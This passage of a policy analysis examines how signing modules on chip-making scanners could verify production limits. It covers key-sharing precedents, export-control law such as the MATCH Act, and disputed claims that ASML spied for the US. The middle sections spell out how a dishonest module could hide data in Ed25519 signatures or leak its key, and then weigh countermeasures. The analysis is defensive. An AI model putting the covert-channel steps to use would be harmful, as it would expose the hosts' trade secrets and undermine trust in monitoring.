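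A chip agreement would not have to wait for quorum cryptography, because a rule for five seats does not need it. Each party could sign the certificate with its own ordinary ML-DSA key, and monitors could accept any certificate with the required combination of signatures. The certificate would be a few times longer, but this hardly matters because the parties would issue one only every few years.

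Separate signatures would also show who had approved a false certificate, whereas a standard quorum signature looks the same whichever members took part. *Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026) describes an extension that could fix this by tying the quorum's identity to an ML-DSA signature. But five separate signatures would be simpler to explain to governments that distrust the system.

Several people can sign a certificate without each of them checking it. Anderson recalls that in 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six hydrogen bombs for 36 hours after handlers loaded live missiles onto a plane by mistake. Five checks should have caught the error, but at each one people skipped the work or did it carelessly. If every party to a chip agreement has the same job, each may assume that the others have done it. Giving the parties different jobs makes it easier to see who failed.

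### Tachographs

European lorries already carry a signing system that divides powers among different parties. A tachograph records how long a driver has been at the wheel. The haulage company has the device in its own vehicle and sometimes has a motive to falsify the record. A factory with a scanner would be in much the same position.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799, Annex IC, Appendix 11* (2016) sets out three levels of keys. A European authority holds the root key, e, and certifies one public key for each member state. Each national authority uses its private key, n, to certify the public keys of individual devices, and keeps a record of which device each key is for. Manufacturers, other companies that prepare the equipment, or national authorities may generate the device keys and insert them. An inspector who has only the European public key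 can check the whole chain:

C₁ = Sign(e, national public key)

C₂ = Sign(n, device public key)

s = Sign(d, H(record))

A thief who stole one country's key could certify false devices only in that country's name. The European authority also has some control over how the countries work. Bishop and Nordvik set out a common policy for the Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Digital Tachograph System European Root Policy*, and the Dutch policy, Bakker's *The Netherlands' Member State Authority (NL-MSA) Certificate Policy* (2024), is marked for approval by the European root authority.

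The tachograph system shows that a root authority, governments and manufacturers can share the work across a continent, but two of its choices would be unsafe for scanners. First, it lets national authorities certify devices on their own territory. That makes sense when the suspected cheat is a haulage company, but in a chip agreement the suspect may be the state itself. Second, it lets manufacturers create the device keys outside the device. The version of *Appendix 11* in British law requires whoever handles private keys to keep them confidential while generating, transporting and storing them, but a rival state would have to trust the manufacturer to do so.

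Lorry drivers have also cheated without touching the keys, for instance by placing a magnet near the gearbox sensor so that a moving lorry appears to be parked. A scanner operator might look for an equivalent trick.

### The internet's root key

The internet's address system, which translates names such as those of websites into the numerical addresses that computers use, is a second working precedent. Since 2010, digital signatures have protected the list at the top of the system, called the root zone, and two organisations divide the signing. According to slides by Ondřej Filip, a body belonging to ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the key-signing key, and the American company Verisign manages the key that signs the list itself.

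Verisign's key is valid only if the ICANN key has signed it. A month or two before each quarterly ceremony, Verisign sends ICANN the public keys it wants to use in the following quarter. At the ceremony, staff of both organisations, outside auditors and volunteers from the internet community watch the signing. If Verisign misused a key, ICANN could refuse to sign its keys at the next ceremony.

The key stays in a tamper-resistant device that is never connected to a network and can destroy the key if it detects an intrusion, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the volunteers. Normal activation requires the credentials of three of seven officers, and recovering certain master material requires five of seven other volunteers, as btw.media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* reports. By the formula above, at least five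 officers would have to withhold their credentials to block a signing, but three of the other volunteers could block a recovery. This division is sensible because signing is routine and recovery should be rare.

Three dishonest officers could not sign anything by themselves, because other people control access to the safes and the hardware. The officers' credentials switch on a device that contains the whole key, rather than producing a quorum signature. Similarly, the test-ban body's officers approve certificates that an ordinary key then signs. Using such a device is simpler than FROST, but everyone has to trust it.

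The ceremonies are unusually open. IANA, the ICANN function that runs them, links to scripts, logs, photographs and independent audit reports in *DNSSEC Information*. Suspicious governments could check most of the procedure without attending. A chip inspectorate could publish the same material about its certificates without revealing anything about a factory's output. Both ceremony sites are in the United States, one in Virginia and one in California, but a chip agreement would probably need at least one site outside both the United States and China.

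Quarterly certificate expiry would be a risk for scanners too, because the issuers could stop every factory from producing valid records by not meeting. Certificates that last five years, like the test-ban network's keys, would reduce that risk, but the issuers would have to rely more on revocation.

### Who would hold what on a scanner

The following allocation combines these arrangements. The "opposing side" means the states that monitor a host, plus the vendor if the host does not control that vendor. For an ASML scanner in China, the opposing side would be the United States, the Netherlands and ASML. For one in Arizona, it would be China and a state that China nominated.

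| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Device keys | Nobody outside the modules; the host's module and the inspectorate's module both sign each record |
| Certificates | The host, the inspectorate and any one member of the opposing side, with separate signatures |
| Software approval for the modules | The host, the inspectorate and one state chosen by the opposing side, with separate signatures |
| Software approval for the scanner | The vendor, with a new wafer-count test by the inspectorate after each update |
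| Revocation | The inspectorate and any one other party |

The two modules would generate their device keys in front of witnesses from both sides. The United States would not have its own module in a Chinese scanner, which should make the scheme easier for Beijing to accept and reduce breakdowns. American experts could still dismantle randomly chosen units of the inspectorate's module.

Each party would check something different before signing a certificate. The host would confirm that the inspectorate's module was safe to install. The inspectorate would confirm that the modules inside the registered scanner had generated the keys, and the opposing side would confirm that the machine had no other valid certificate. A host that wanted to certify a laptop as a scanner would have to corrupt the inspectorate and at least one opponent. ASML might be the easiest opponent to win over because it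 sells to the factory, but the host would still need the inspectorate's signature. The host's rivals would need its signature to frame it with a false certificate.

Software for the modules would need approval from all three sides, because a bad update could produce any kind of false record. A delay would usually do little harm, since the old version would keep running. But if the host were exploiting a security flaw, it could refuse to approve the repair. The inspectorate and one other party could then revoke the faulty module's certificate, so the host would need the repaired version to produce valid records again.

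To stop the inspectorate and the United States from using revocation to frame China, the agreement could excuse missing records as long as the host admitted inspectors and accepted replacement modules. Inspectors would count the wafers in the meantime.

The vendor would keep control of the scanner's own software, since nobody else could judge most of the updates. But an update could make the scanner hide one exposure in every 250 from both modules, enough over a year to conceal the 1,000 wafers in the earlier example. If inspectors watched 50 exposures after the update, they would have only about an 18% chance of catching a hidden one. They would need to watch about 750, or three and a half hours of production, to raise the chance to 95%. Software with a switch that stopped the concealment during inspections could still pass, so inspectors would also have to compare the records with the finished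 chips.

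## Whether signed records can leave a factory without carrying secrets

However the parties divide the keys, some data has to leave the factory, and the host will worry that it carries secrets. The agreed fields of an exposure record may reveal more than they seem to. A foreign signing module could also hide information in its signatures that the host cannot read.

### What scanner data reveals

A wafer count reveals a factory's output directly. It can also help a rival estimate yield, the share of chips that work, which chipmakers guard closely because it largely determines their costs. Suppose the records show 10,000 wafers receiving their first layer and 9,600 receiving their last, so the factory scrapped about 4%. At 65 large chips per wafer, the remaining wafers had room for 624,000 chips. If the customer reports sales of 400,000 and holds no stock, the yield was about 64%.

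Timestamps can reveal process settings. At 220 wafers an hour, a scanner spends about 16 seconds on each wafer. If the interval lengthens to 20 seconds, the factory has probably raised the dose of light or started printing a different layout. Records stamped to the second would therefore give a competitor some information about the process even if they left out the dose.

The table compares what the main kinds of data reveal with what a monitor would need to check a production limit.

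| Data | What it could reveal | Does the vendor see it in normal service? | Does the monitor need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wafers | Output, idle capacity, sudden large orders | Yes | Yes |
| Exact times | Dose and layout, maintenance problems | Yes | No, the hour is enough |
| Repeated exposures | Rework, and part of the yield | Probably | Only as a total |
| Dose, focus and alignment corrections | Process settings | Often, when tracing faults | No |
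| Mask identity | Product mix and customers | Sometimes | Only if the limit covers particular chips |

ASML cannot learn the yield from its scanners, because they do not test finished chips, and the customer decides how much to tell ASML about its products. ASML does know roughly how busy each scanner is, through its engineers and the scanner's connection to the company. An inspectorate or a rival state has neither source, so it would learn far more from the same records.

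### The "eyes and ears" claim

A host might still ask what the vendor does with its knowledge. Baazil and Koc, two journalists who had covered ASML for Bloomberg News, claimed in their Dutch book about the company, *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* (November 2025), that ASML had offered to report to the United States on its Chinese customers.

3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US* summarises the claim. The Netherlands had agreed in January 2023 to restrict exports of DUV scanners to China from that September, with full effect from January 2024. Under an informal understanding, ASML would until then ship only a limited number it was contractually obliged to deliver. According to the book, it shipped more, and Washington demanded that it regain American trust. The United States also wanted ASML to stop servicing machines already in China. Peter Wennink, then ASML's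 chief executive, allegedly proposed that its engineers keep servicing them and report on developments inside the Chinese companies. The book quotes a senior US official as saying that ASML could be Washington's "eyes and ears in China".

On the day the story broke, ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) called any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "factually incorrect" and "significantly misleading". ASML also said it had told the journalists before publication that the book contained highly inaccurate statements. Two weeks earlier, in written answers to the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur (2025), ASML had said that it never shared information about other companies or customers. That remark is weak evidence about its dealings with governments, because ASML was explaining why it would not discuss a list of possible customers with reporters.

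The claim rests on anonymous sources. Baazil and Koc say they spoke to more than 100 people in the governments and companies involved, whose names they know but do not publish. They also say each important revelation comes from several sources, never all from one side. Outsiders cannot check this. The quoted phrase comes from an American official and describes what ASML could become, so it is weaker evidence than a record of the offer itself.

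Sanne van der Lugt, a China expert at the Leiden Asia Center, has questioned the journalists' sources. In the opinion article *ASML deserved better* (van der Lugt, 2025), she wrote that Koc had told her privately the US government deliberately leaked information behind some of his earlier ASML stories. Her account is one person's report of a private conversation, and it does not concern this claim. It still suggests caution, since American officials might have wanted Beijing to distrust ASML, or wanted ASML to look more compliant than it was.

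The public evidence does not settle whether ASML made the offer. A Chinese factory would have reason to worry either way, because the alleged plan was feasible. The engineers already had access and could have reported what they saw without a signing key. This risk would exist whoever held the keys, and letting ASML hold them would add little to it.

### Counting missiles without finding them

A signing module poses a different kind of risk because it can send secrets abroad even while the host monitors it. Simmons discovered this problem while examining a plan to count nuclear missiles.

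According to Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, the United States was considering in 1978 how to let the Soviet Union verify the number of Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos contained them. In the plan described in Anderson's textbook chapter, *Nuclear Command and Control*, trucks would move 100 missiles among the silos at random, so a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000. A Soviet sensor package in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign that single fact and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring facility.

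The Americans could read the message, but the Soviet Union would design the signature method. If each signature could hide ten extra bits, the package could also send its silo number, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 (2¹⁰) silos. Moscow would then know where every missile was, although each message would appear to contain only "missile" or "no missile".

Parts of this history are doubtful. SALT II, the arms treaty of 1979, did not limit the United States to 100 Minuteman missiles, and the best-known plan to shuffle missiles between shelters was for a newer missile, the MX. Simmons wrote his account about 20 years after the events and may have mixed up some details. The two governments never used the scheme. The weakness in the signatures is real, though, and anyone can check the mathematics.

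Simmons called the hidden route a subliminal channel. His first version used an encryption method that could turn the same message into two different coded texts. The host decoded whichever text it received and found the message it expected, while the receiver learned one extra bit from which text the sender had chosen. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), he showed that some digital signatures could hide as much information as the open message carried.

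### How a signature hides a message

Ed25519, a widely used signature method, makes Schnorr signatures, as FROST does. When one module signs alone, with the secret one-time number r, the calculation is

s = r + h·d (mod L)

Here d is the device key and L is a fixed, very large number. The module also publishes R, which is computed from r, but nobody can in practice recover r from it. The value h is a hash of R, the public key and the record, so anyone can calculate it. The signature consists of R and s.

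Someone who knows d can rearrange the equation to recover the one-time number:

r = s − h·d (mod L)

A dishonest module can therefore use its message as r. For example, let L = 101, d = 17 and h = 5. To send the number 42, the module sets r = 42 and calculates s = 42 + 5 × 17 = 127, which is 26 modulo 101. An accomplice with the device key calculates 26 − 5 × 17 = −59, which is 42 modulo 101. The signature passes the host's check, as it would with any other r.

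Ed25519 requires a module to calculate r from the record and a secret, but this doesn't stop the module from hiding data in its signatures. Hartl (2018), in *Subliminal Channels in High-Speed Signatures*, points out that nobody can check the calculation without the secret. A module could calculate r differently, and its signatures would still be valid. Hartl puts the capacity for hidden data at about 252 bits per Ed25519 signature.

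Whoever has a copy of the device key can therefore read the widest channel. Nobody should have a copy, but a dishonest manufacturer could program the module to generate a key that the manufacturer could predict.

There is also a narrower channel that works without the key. The module tries values of r until an agreed part of R, such as its last ten bits, matches the message. Matching ten bits takes 1,024 attempts on average, and each extra bit doubles that number. The accomplice then reads the message from those bits of R.

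A module can use the narrow channel to leak its device key, which opens the wide one. Sending the 252-bit key ten bits at a time takes 26 signatures, or about eight minutes at 200 wafers an hour. With the key, the accomplice could read 252 bits from every later signature and could also forge records to frame the host.

### How much could get out

Assume that a scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour, day and night, and that its module signs one record per wafer. That makes 4,800 signatures a day. With the device key, an accomplice could receive

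4,800 × 252 bits = 1,209,600 bits, or about 151 kilobytes a day

The table shows how the capacity changes if the accomplice lacks the key or the module signs less often.

| Signatures | Accomplice has the device key? | Hidden data per day | What would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per wafer | Yes | 151 kilobytes | 31 bytes about every wafer, enough for dose, focus and mask |
| One per wafer | No | 6 kilobytes | The mask used for every wafer, from a list of 1,024 |
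| One per day | Yes | 32 bytes | 16 figures of two bytes each |
| One per day | No | 10 bits | One number from 0 to 1,023 |

Six kilobytes a day is small by modern standards, but it would be enough to reveal a factory's complete product mix, and even 32 bytes could hold the day's yield, rework and average dose. Hartl was more concerned about sensors in electricity grids, which may sign 50 measurements a second and could therefore leak about 900 times as much as a scanner.

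The figures are upper limits, because a module can leak only the data it has. In the missile scheme, the secret was the sensor's own location, so the designers could not keep it from the sensor. A scanner's location is no secret from the monitor, and the module does not need data on the dose or the mask. If a one-way cable sent the module only a pulse for each wafer, the module could have almost nothing secret to put in its 151 kilobytes of hidden capacity. It could still leak exact times, from which an accomplice might infer some process settings, but not a list of masks.

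Limiting the module's inputs is the most useful protection because it works with any signature method the parties choose. Limiting them becomes harder if the agreement covers only AI chips and the record has to name the mask. The host would then need to prevent the signature from carrying any message.

### Signatures with no room for a message

Anderson recommends a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message, such as RSA. The module calculates the number s that satisfies

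sᵉ = H(m) (mod n)

where n and e form the public key. If the parties generate the key pair correctly, exactly one value of s works. The host only has to check the signature to know that the module had no choice about it. The parties would need to avoid common versions of RSA that add random data before signing, since this would reopen the channel.

A large quantum computer could break RSA. Hartl found that it could also break every known method for a closely related family of functions, which also allow just one valid answer. Cryptographers have since proposed candidates meant to resist quantum computers, but none is an established standard. ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant standard, allows many valid signatures for the same record. RSA could still be used until a large quantum computer seemed close, because the monitor receives each record soon after the exposure and can keep its own copy.

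Another remedy is to give the host each device key after the module stops using it. With the old key and any secret used to derive the one-time numbers, the host could recalculate every number and check whether the module had followed the rule. A single wrong value would show that it had not. If modules changed keys monthly, the host would have 144,000 signatures to check for each scanner, which an ordinary computer could do easily.

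However, the check would expose a leak late, and a module could send 4.5 megabytes in the month before it. Simmons recognised a similar problem in older systems that used the same secret key for encoding and decoding. The host could receive the key only after the message had been sent, and had to trust the sender until then.

Disclosing keys also helps forgers. Anyone with a retired key can sign false records with old dates, so both sides would have to exchange signed receipts for the month's records before the key is disclosed. The module would also need a function for releasing its key, and a host that found a way to trigger that function early could forge current records.

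The check works only if the module calculates r by a fixed rule. Preuß Mattsson (2022), in *Deterministic ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures with Additional Randomness*, warns that signatures made this way may be vulnerable to physical attacks that measure a device or disturb its calculations. The paper proposes adding randomness again, but that would let a dishonest module hide its message there.

This matters because the host has the module in its building and can measure the electricity it uses. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) describes such an attack on ECDSA and explains that learning even part of the one-time number over many signatures can be enough to recover the private key. A rule that protects the host from espionage could therefore make it easier for the host to steal the key.

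### Choosing the random number together

The host could avoid this conflict by helping to choose r. Hartl adapts a protocol by Zhang and colleagues, and a simplified version for a scanner would have four steps. B is a public starting point. Multiplying it by a secret number gives a result from which nobody can in practice recover that number.

1. The host's computer picks two secret random numbers, w and e, and sends the module w·e·B.
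2. The module picks its own secret number, a, and returns a·w·e·B.
3. The host removes e to get R = a·w·B, and then tells the module w.
4. The module sets r = a·w and signs the record. The host forwards the signature only if it contains the expected R.

The module must commit to a before it receives w, so it cannot steer the result. Because a stays secret from the host, the host cannot work out r or the device key. A dishonest module could still leak data by faking failures and requesting restarts until the result matched the bits it was sending. But leaking ten bits this way would take about 1,024 attempts, and the host could count the restarts.

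Hartl concluded that none of the available remedies was practical for Ed25519, and objected to this one because the full protocol requires six messages per signature. That is a serious burden for a device that signs 50 times a second, but a scanner signs once every 18 seconds, and the messages would travel only along a cable inside the factory.

In a simpler alternative, the module prepares its values of R in advance and gives the host a numbered list. Record 48,213 must then use entry 48,213, so the module cannot choose R based on data it receives later. A year's list for one scanner would take only about 56 megabytes, though Hartl counts the storage as a disadvantage. The module could create the list before anyone connected it to the scanner, when it held no factory secrets.

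Such a list could still reveal the device key through its first 26 entries, so the host should contribute randomness when the module creates the list. The module would also need reliable memory. If it reused an entry for a different record after a power failure, anyone with both signatures could work out the device key.

Hartl also describes a method by Bohli and colleagues in which the signer proves that it calculated r correctly without revealing r. The proof takes several megabytes per signature. At five megabytes each, a scanner would produce 24 gigabytes of proofs a day, all of which could stay in the factory. The proofs could themselves contain hidden messages, so the host would have to remove the proofs before forwarding the records. Checking only a random sample of the proofs would reduce the work.

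Joint randomness seems the best of these remedies for scanners. It blocks both the wide and narrow channels as the module signs, without requiring anyone to disclose a key. The host can stop the signatures by refusing to take part, but it could already do that by unplugging the module.

### Records that the host can read

None of this helps if the host cannot read the records. An encrypted record could contain the scanner's complete process settings without the host knowing. The module should therefore output its records unencrypted, so that the host can check each one before forwarding it.

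Leaving the records unencrypted could let outsiders read them. Coram, Hymel and colleagues argue that data from nuclear monitoring needs to be confidential as well as authentic, and that an adversary could undermine the inspectors' work just by reading it. Competitors would also like to read a factory's wafer counts. To prevent this, the host could inspect the signed record and then use its own computer to encrypt it for the monitor, so the foreign module would have no influence over the encryption.

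The record should also contain as few details as possible that the module can choose freely. A running number cannot carry a message because the host knows what the next one must be. If time stamps have three decimal places, however, the module could use the last three digits to send a number from 0 to 999. Rounding times to the hour would close that channel and hide the interval between wafers. The module could also send information by delaying some records slightly, so the host should collect all records and release them at a fixed time each day.

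Using fewer signatures leaves even less room to hide data. The module could combine each day's 4,800 records into a single hash and sign only that, leaving the records in the factory for inspectors to sample. If the hashes form a tree, in which each hash combines two below it, an inspector can check any one record with 13 other hashes, or about 416 bytes. But the monitor would automatically receive less evidence and would depend on the host to produce the rest when asked.

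### The Red Box

The host may also want to remove a sensitive detail from a record, but doing so would invalidate an ordinary signature and leave the rest of the record unverifiable.

*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a device that avoids this problem, the Red Box, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States was developing for monitoring nuclear warheads. The box connects to a set of sensors and combines shared secret keys with public-key signatures. It verifies that the data came from genuine monitoring equipment, then signs the data and passes it to the host. The host reviews the data, redacts it if necessary and forwards it to the monitor, who can still confirm that what remains is authentic.

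One way to achieve this for a scanner would be to hash each field separately and sign the hashes together:

s = Sign(d, H(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄))

The four hashes might represent the scanner's identity, the running number, the hour and the mask. To hide the mask, the host deletes that field and sends h₄ in its place. The monitor calculates the other three hashes from the visible fields, combines them with h₄ and checks the signature. The host still cannot replace the mask with a different one.

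A hash alone would not conceal much. If the factory owned 1,000 masks, the monitor could hash all 1,000 names to find the match. The box should add a long random number to each field before hashing it. The host should supply these numbers, because a foreign box that chose them could hide messages in the ones attached to visible fields, which the monitor would see.

A host could use unlimited redaction to cheat, so the agreement would have to forbid hiding the scanner's identity, the running number or the hour. If the running number is always visible, as it is on the sensors described in slides by Sandia National Laboratories (2019), a host could redact the mask from record 48,213 but could not conceal the record itself.

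Inspectors could examine some hidden fields inside the factory without taking copies away. Suppose 2% of a factory's redacted records hid masks for AI chips prohibited by the agreement. If inspectors chose 100 of the redacted records at random and looked at the masks, they would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one violation. The factory would reveal 100 masks to a few people instead of its entire product mix to a foreign government.

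The host has to forward the signature intact, so host review cannot remove a message hidden in it. A Red Box for scanners would therefore still need one of the cryptographic remedies, unless it received so little input that it had nothing to leak.

### Software and service staff

Even with a perfect signing module, more secrets could leak through the scanner itself. The scanner's software handles dose, focus and alignment data that the module never receives, and its service connection can carry far more than 151 kilobytes a day. A software update could add a few process settings to an error report, and the host would struggle to notice them in a file that only the vendor fully understands. The host could route the connection through its own computers and open it only during repairs, but would then lose some of the vendor's continuous support.

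A module can also contain hidden hardware, such as a small radio transmitter. Shielding the module would help, and the Los Alamos procedure would let both sides dismantle randomly chosen units. Neither precaution protects against a part swapped in during a later repair, so the host would have to inspect replacements as carefully as the original.

Scanners need constant servicing, so a factory cannot simply keep the vendor's engineers out. An engineer with a 64-gigabyte memory stick could carry out more data than the widest signature channel would leak in 1,100 years. An experienced engineer might also remember the factory's approximate output and main production problems without copying anything.

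ASML has lost secrets to its staff. In a statement about the theft that led to the 2018 court ruling, ASML said a handful of employees in Silicon Valley had stolen software for improving masks and planned to sell a competing product to one of ASML's South Korean customers. The court awarded ASML $223 million. Baazil and Koc describe another employee who stole confidential data at ASML's headquarters and then went to work for Huawei. These people took ASML's secrets rather than a customer's, but an engineer with access to a customer's chip factory could steal that customer's secrets too.

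A host can reduce this risk by escorting engineers, searching their equipment and giving them data about only the fault they came to repair. It could also ask the vendor to train local staff for routine work. Chipmakers already accept some exposure to keep their scanners running. They have no such reason to accept it from an inspectorate, so the inspectorate's engineers should have access to the signing module and its sensor but not to the scanner's service data.

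## How far governments can direct the vendors

ASML, Nikon and Canon depend on export licences, and the governments that grant them could try to control how the companies use a scanner's keys. A government could openly forbid a vendor to ship parts, service machines or renew certificates, or secretly get it to hand over data or sign altered software.

When a government pressures a vendor openly, the main risk is that scanners stop producing valid records. Suppose China had 600 scanners with five-year certificates, issued at an even rate. Ten certificates would expire each month, so a year's ban on renewals would leave 120 scanners without a valid certificate, even if no module broke. Because the ban would be public, everyone would know why those scanners' records no longer passed the checks.

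A government could make the records false by secretly pressuring a vendor. It would target the software-approval key or the issuing key, whereas a demand for data would require neither. Outsiders might not notice the pressure or the demand for years.

### From one EUV scanner to whole factories

The open pressure on ASML began over a single EUV scanner, which the Dutch government licensed for sale to a Chinese customer in 2018. A Reuters investigation published in January 2020 reported that American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. At the time, the United States could control a foreign product bound for China if American parts made up more than 25% of its value, but an audit found that the scanner was below that threshold. Washington therefore lobbied the Dutch government, which let the licence lapse in 2019 and did not renew it.

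In October 2022 the United States restricted what its citizens and residents could do for advanced Chinese chip factories. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China until further notice. The Dutch government had not yet changed its rules, but the United States could still restrict what part of the company's workforce did.

When the Dutch controls on DUV scanners began in September 2023, ASML still held licences to deliver some of the machines until the end of the year. On 1 January 2024 the company announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had asked for the shipments to stop. A government could revoke a vendor's licence to issue certificates just as suddenly.

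The United States also claimed authority in October 2023 over some older ASML scanners bound for advanced Chinese factories, if they contained any American parts. The Netherlands took over the licensing of those models in September 2024, so ASML then needed permission from the Dutch government instead of the American one.

### The remote shutdown report

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and its largest customer, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, could remotely disable EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. American officials had asked their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts what would happen to the machines in a war. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could shut them off. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

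The claim that ASML can disable EUV scanners in Taiwan is plausible, since ASML's scanners need regular updates and stay in contact with the company. But it is not evidence that ASML can disable the DUV scanners in Chinese factories.

If ASML has a switch that can stop its scanners, a government that can direct the company can use it no matter who holds the signing keys. Stopping a scanner would hurt the factory but would not corrupt the evidence, because a stopped scanner makes no wafers that someone could hide.

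### The MATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would extend this pressure from new machines to the ones China already has. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced it in April with members of both parties. The bill covers at least all immersion DUV scanners. Exporting them to anywhere in China or servicing them there would require a licence, which officials would have to refuse. Factories that foreign companies already own in China would be exempt.

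The bill is even stricter about advanced Chinese chip factories and any site belonging to certain companies, where it would restrict almost every item connected to American technology, not only immersion scanners. Senate Democrats listed the main companies as CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, and said the restrictions would end all foreign exports, servicing and technical support. So Canon's older machines at SMIC would lose their support too, even though Canon does not sell immersion scanners.

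The United States would first ask its allies to adopt the same rules, in the following steps:

1. Within 60 days of the Act becoming law, officials list the equipment and factories it covers.
2. Within 90 days, they brief Congress on the talks with allied governments.
3. Within 150 days, they certify whether each ally has adopted matching controls. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days.
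4. If an ally has not, and officials certify that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department applies American controls to that ally's exports and servicing.

If the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the extension. An ally could choose only whether its own officials or American ones refused the licences, so servicing would depend on a government's permission either way.

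The Senate bill would not apply the 25% threshold that frustrated Washington over the EUV scanner. It reaches foreign products with any American content, as well as products containing chips presumed to have been designed or made with American technology, which covers practically every modern machine. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a company that disobeyed could lose access to American technology, be fined or have assets seized. ASML could hardly accept losing that access, since its subsidiary in San Diego builds the light sources for its scanners.

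The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) is similar but would expire after five years. A scanner's certificate might also last five years, so every certificate issued before the ban could expire before the ban does.

The campaign group FDD Action (2026), which supports the ban, argued that losing service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. This is an advocate's estimate, and Chinese engineers would presumably learn to do some of the repairs. But it shows that the ban's supporters want the factories to stop working, which is a different aim from counting their wafers.

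In July 2026 Congress moved to attach the Act and two other measures to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called this a new escalation. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators had kept the 150-day period but had replaced the outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines with a requirement for American permission. *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (الاقتصادية) described the changes to the three measures as slight. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill.

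### Would renewing a certificate count as servicing?

Both introduced versions define servicing in the same words. The definition covers any servicing of equipment or components, in person or remote, and gives a long list of examples, but it does not mention certificates or attestation. The table applies the definition to the work a vendor would do if it held the keys to a scanner in a restricted Chinese factory.

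| Task | Covered by the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting or replacing a signing module | Almost certainly | The list includes installation and repair |
| Updating the module's software | Yes | The list includes software and firmware updates |
| Training local staff to look after modules | Yes | The list includes training |
| Investigating a gap in the records | Probably | The list includes diagnosing and troubleshooting |
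| Renewing a certificate from abroad | Unclear | It might be "technical assistance", but it changes nothing in the machine |
| Revoking a certificate | Probably not | The vendor can publish the notice without touching the scanner |
| Checking signatures outside China | No | Nobody services any equipment |

Whether renewing a certificate requires a licence could depend on the module's design. If the scanner stopped working when its certificate expired, a renewal would keep it running, much as a repair does. If the certificate only allowed outsiders to check the records, ASML could argue that a renewal was administrative. A cautious company would ask for a licence in both cases, because the examples are not a complete list and the penalties are severe.

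The vendor could therefore probably still revoke certificates but might be unable to replace them. A replacement module would almost certainly contain a chip covered by the Act, so the Act would also restrict the module's export to the factory.

Moving the keys to an inspectorate would not solve the problem, because the definition does not specify who does the work. An inspectorate engineer who fitted a module to an ASML scanner at SMIC might also need an American licence, at least if the engineer was American or the module contained American technology.

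The introduced versions contain no exception for treaty monitoring. The softened rule would help, since Washington could choose to license certificate renewals. But the United States would then control China's ability to prove its compliance. It could delay a licence, wait for a certificate to expire and accuse China of failing to report. It might also attach conditions, such as requiring ASML to report on the factories it visited. That would openly require the kind of reporting that, according to the disputed "eyes and ears" claim, was offered privately.

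An agreement would therefore need an exemption in American law, and matching ones in the Netherlands and Japan. A presidential promise would be a weak substitute, because a president cannot ordinarily set aside an act of Congress by making a deal with another government. Congress could write the exemption into the law that puts the agreement into effect. The exemption should cover certificates, replacement modules, their software and the visits to fit and test them.

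An exemption from the service ban for attestation repairs would be awkward to draft. If the scanner's own wafer sensor failed, repairing it would restore the records but also help the factory make chips. Supporters of the ban would want the exemption to exclude such repairs, but without them the module might have no reliable data to sign. One compromise would be to permit repairs to the few parts that supply the wafer count, with an inspector watching.

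### How far Dutch resistance goes

The Dutch government has opposed the Act in unusually blunt terms. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reported the government's formal rejection on 18 November, on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government considered the Act's reach unacceptable between partners. Eight days later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

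Other European governments may help. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relayed Reuters' report that Sjoerdsma was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the Act. If it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should negotiate export controls rather than impose them on one another, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

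The Dutch government does not always do what Washington wants. It adopted its DUV controls nearly a year after the American restrictions of October 2022, and it let ASML continue servicing machines in China when Washington wanted that to stop. A Dutch minister who refuses an American request in public might also refuse to let ASML frame a Chinese factory.

The results have been less impressive than the speeches. The Dutch government let the EUV licence lapse, introduced the DUV controls and revoked part of a licence, each time after American pressure. Quell reported that the cabinet was already preparing for the new Act to pass.

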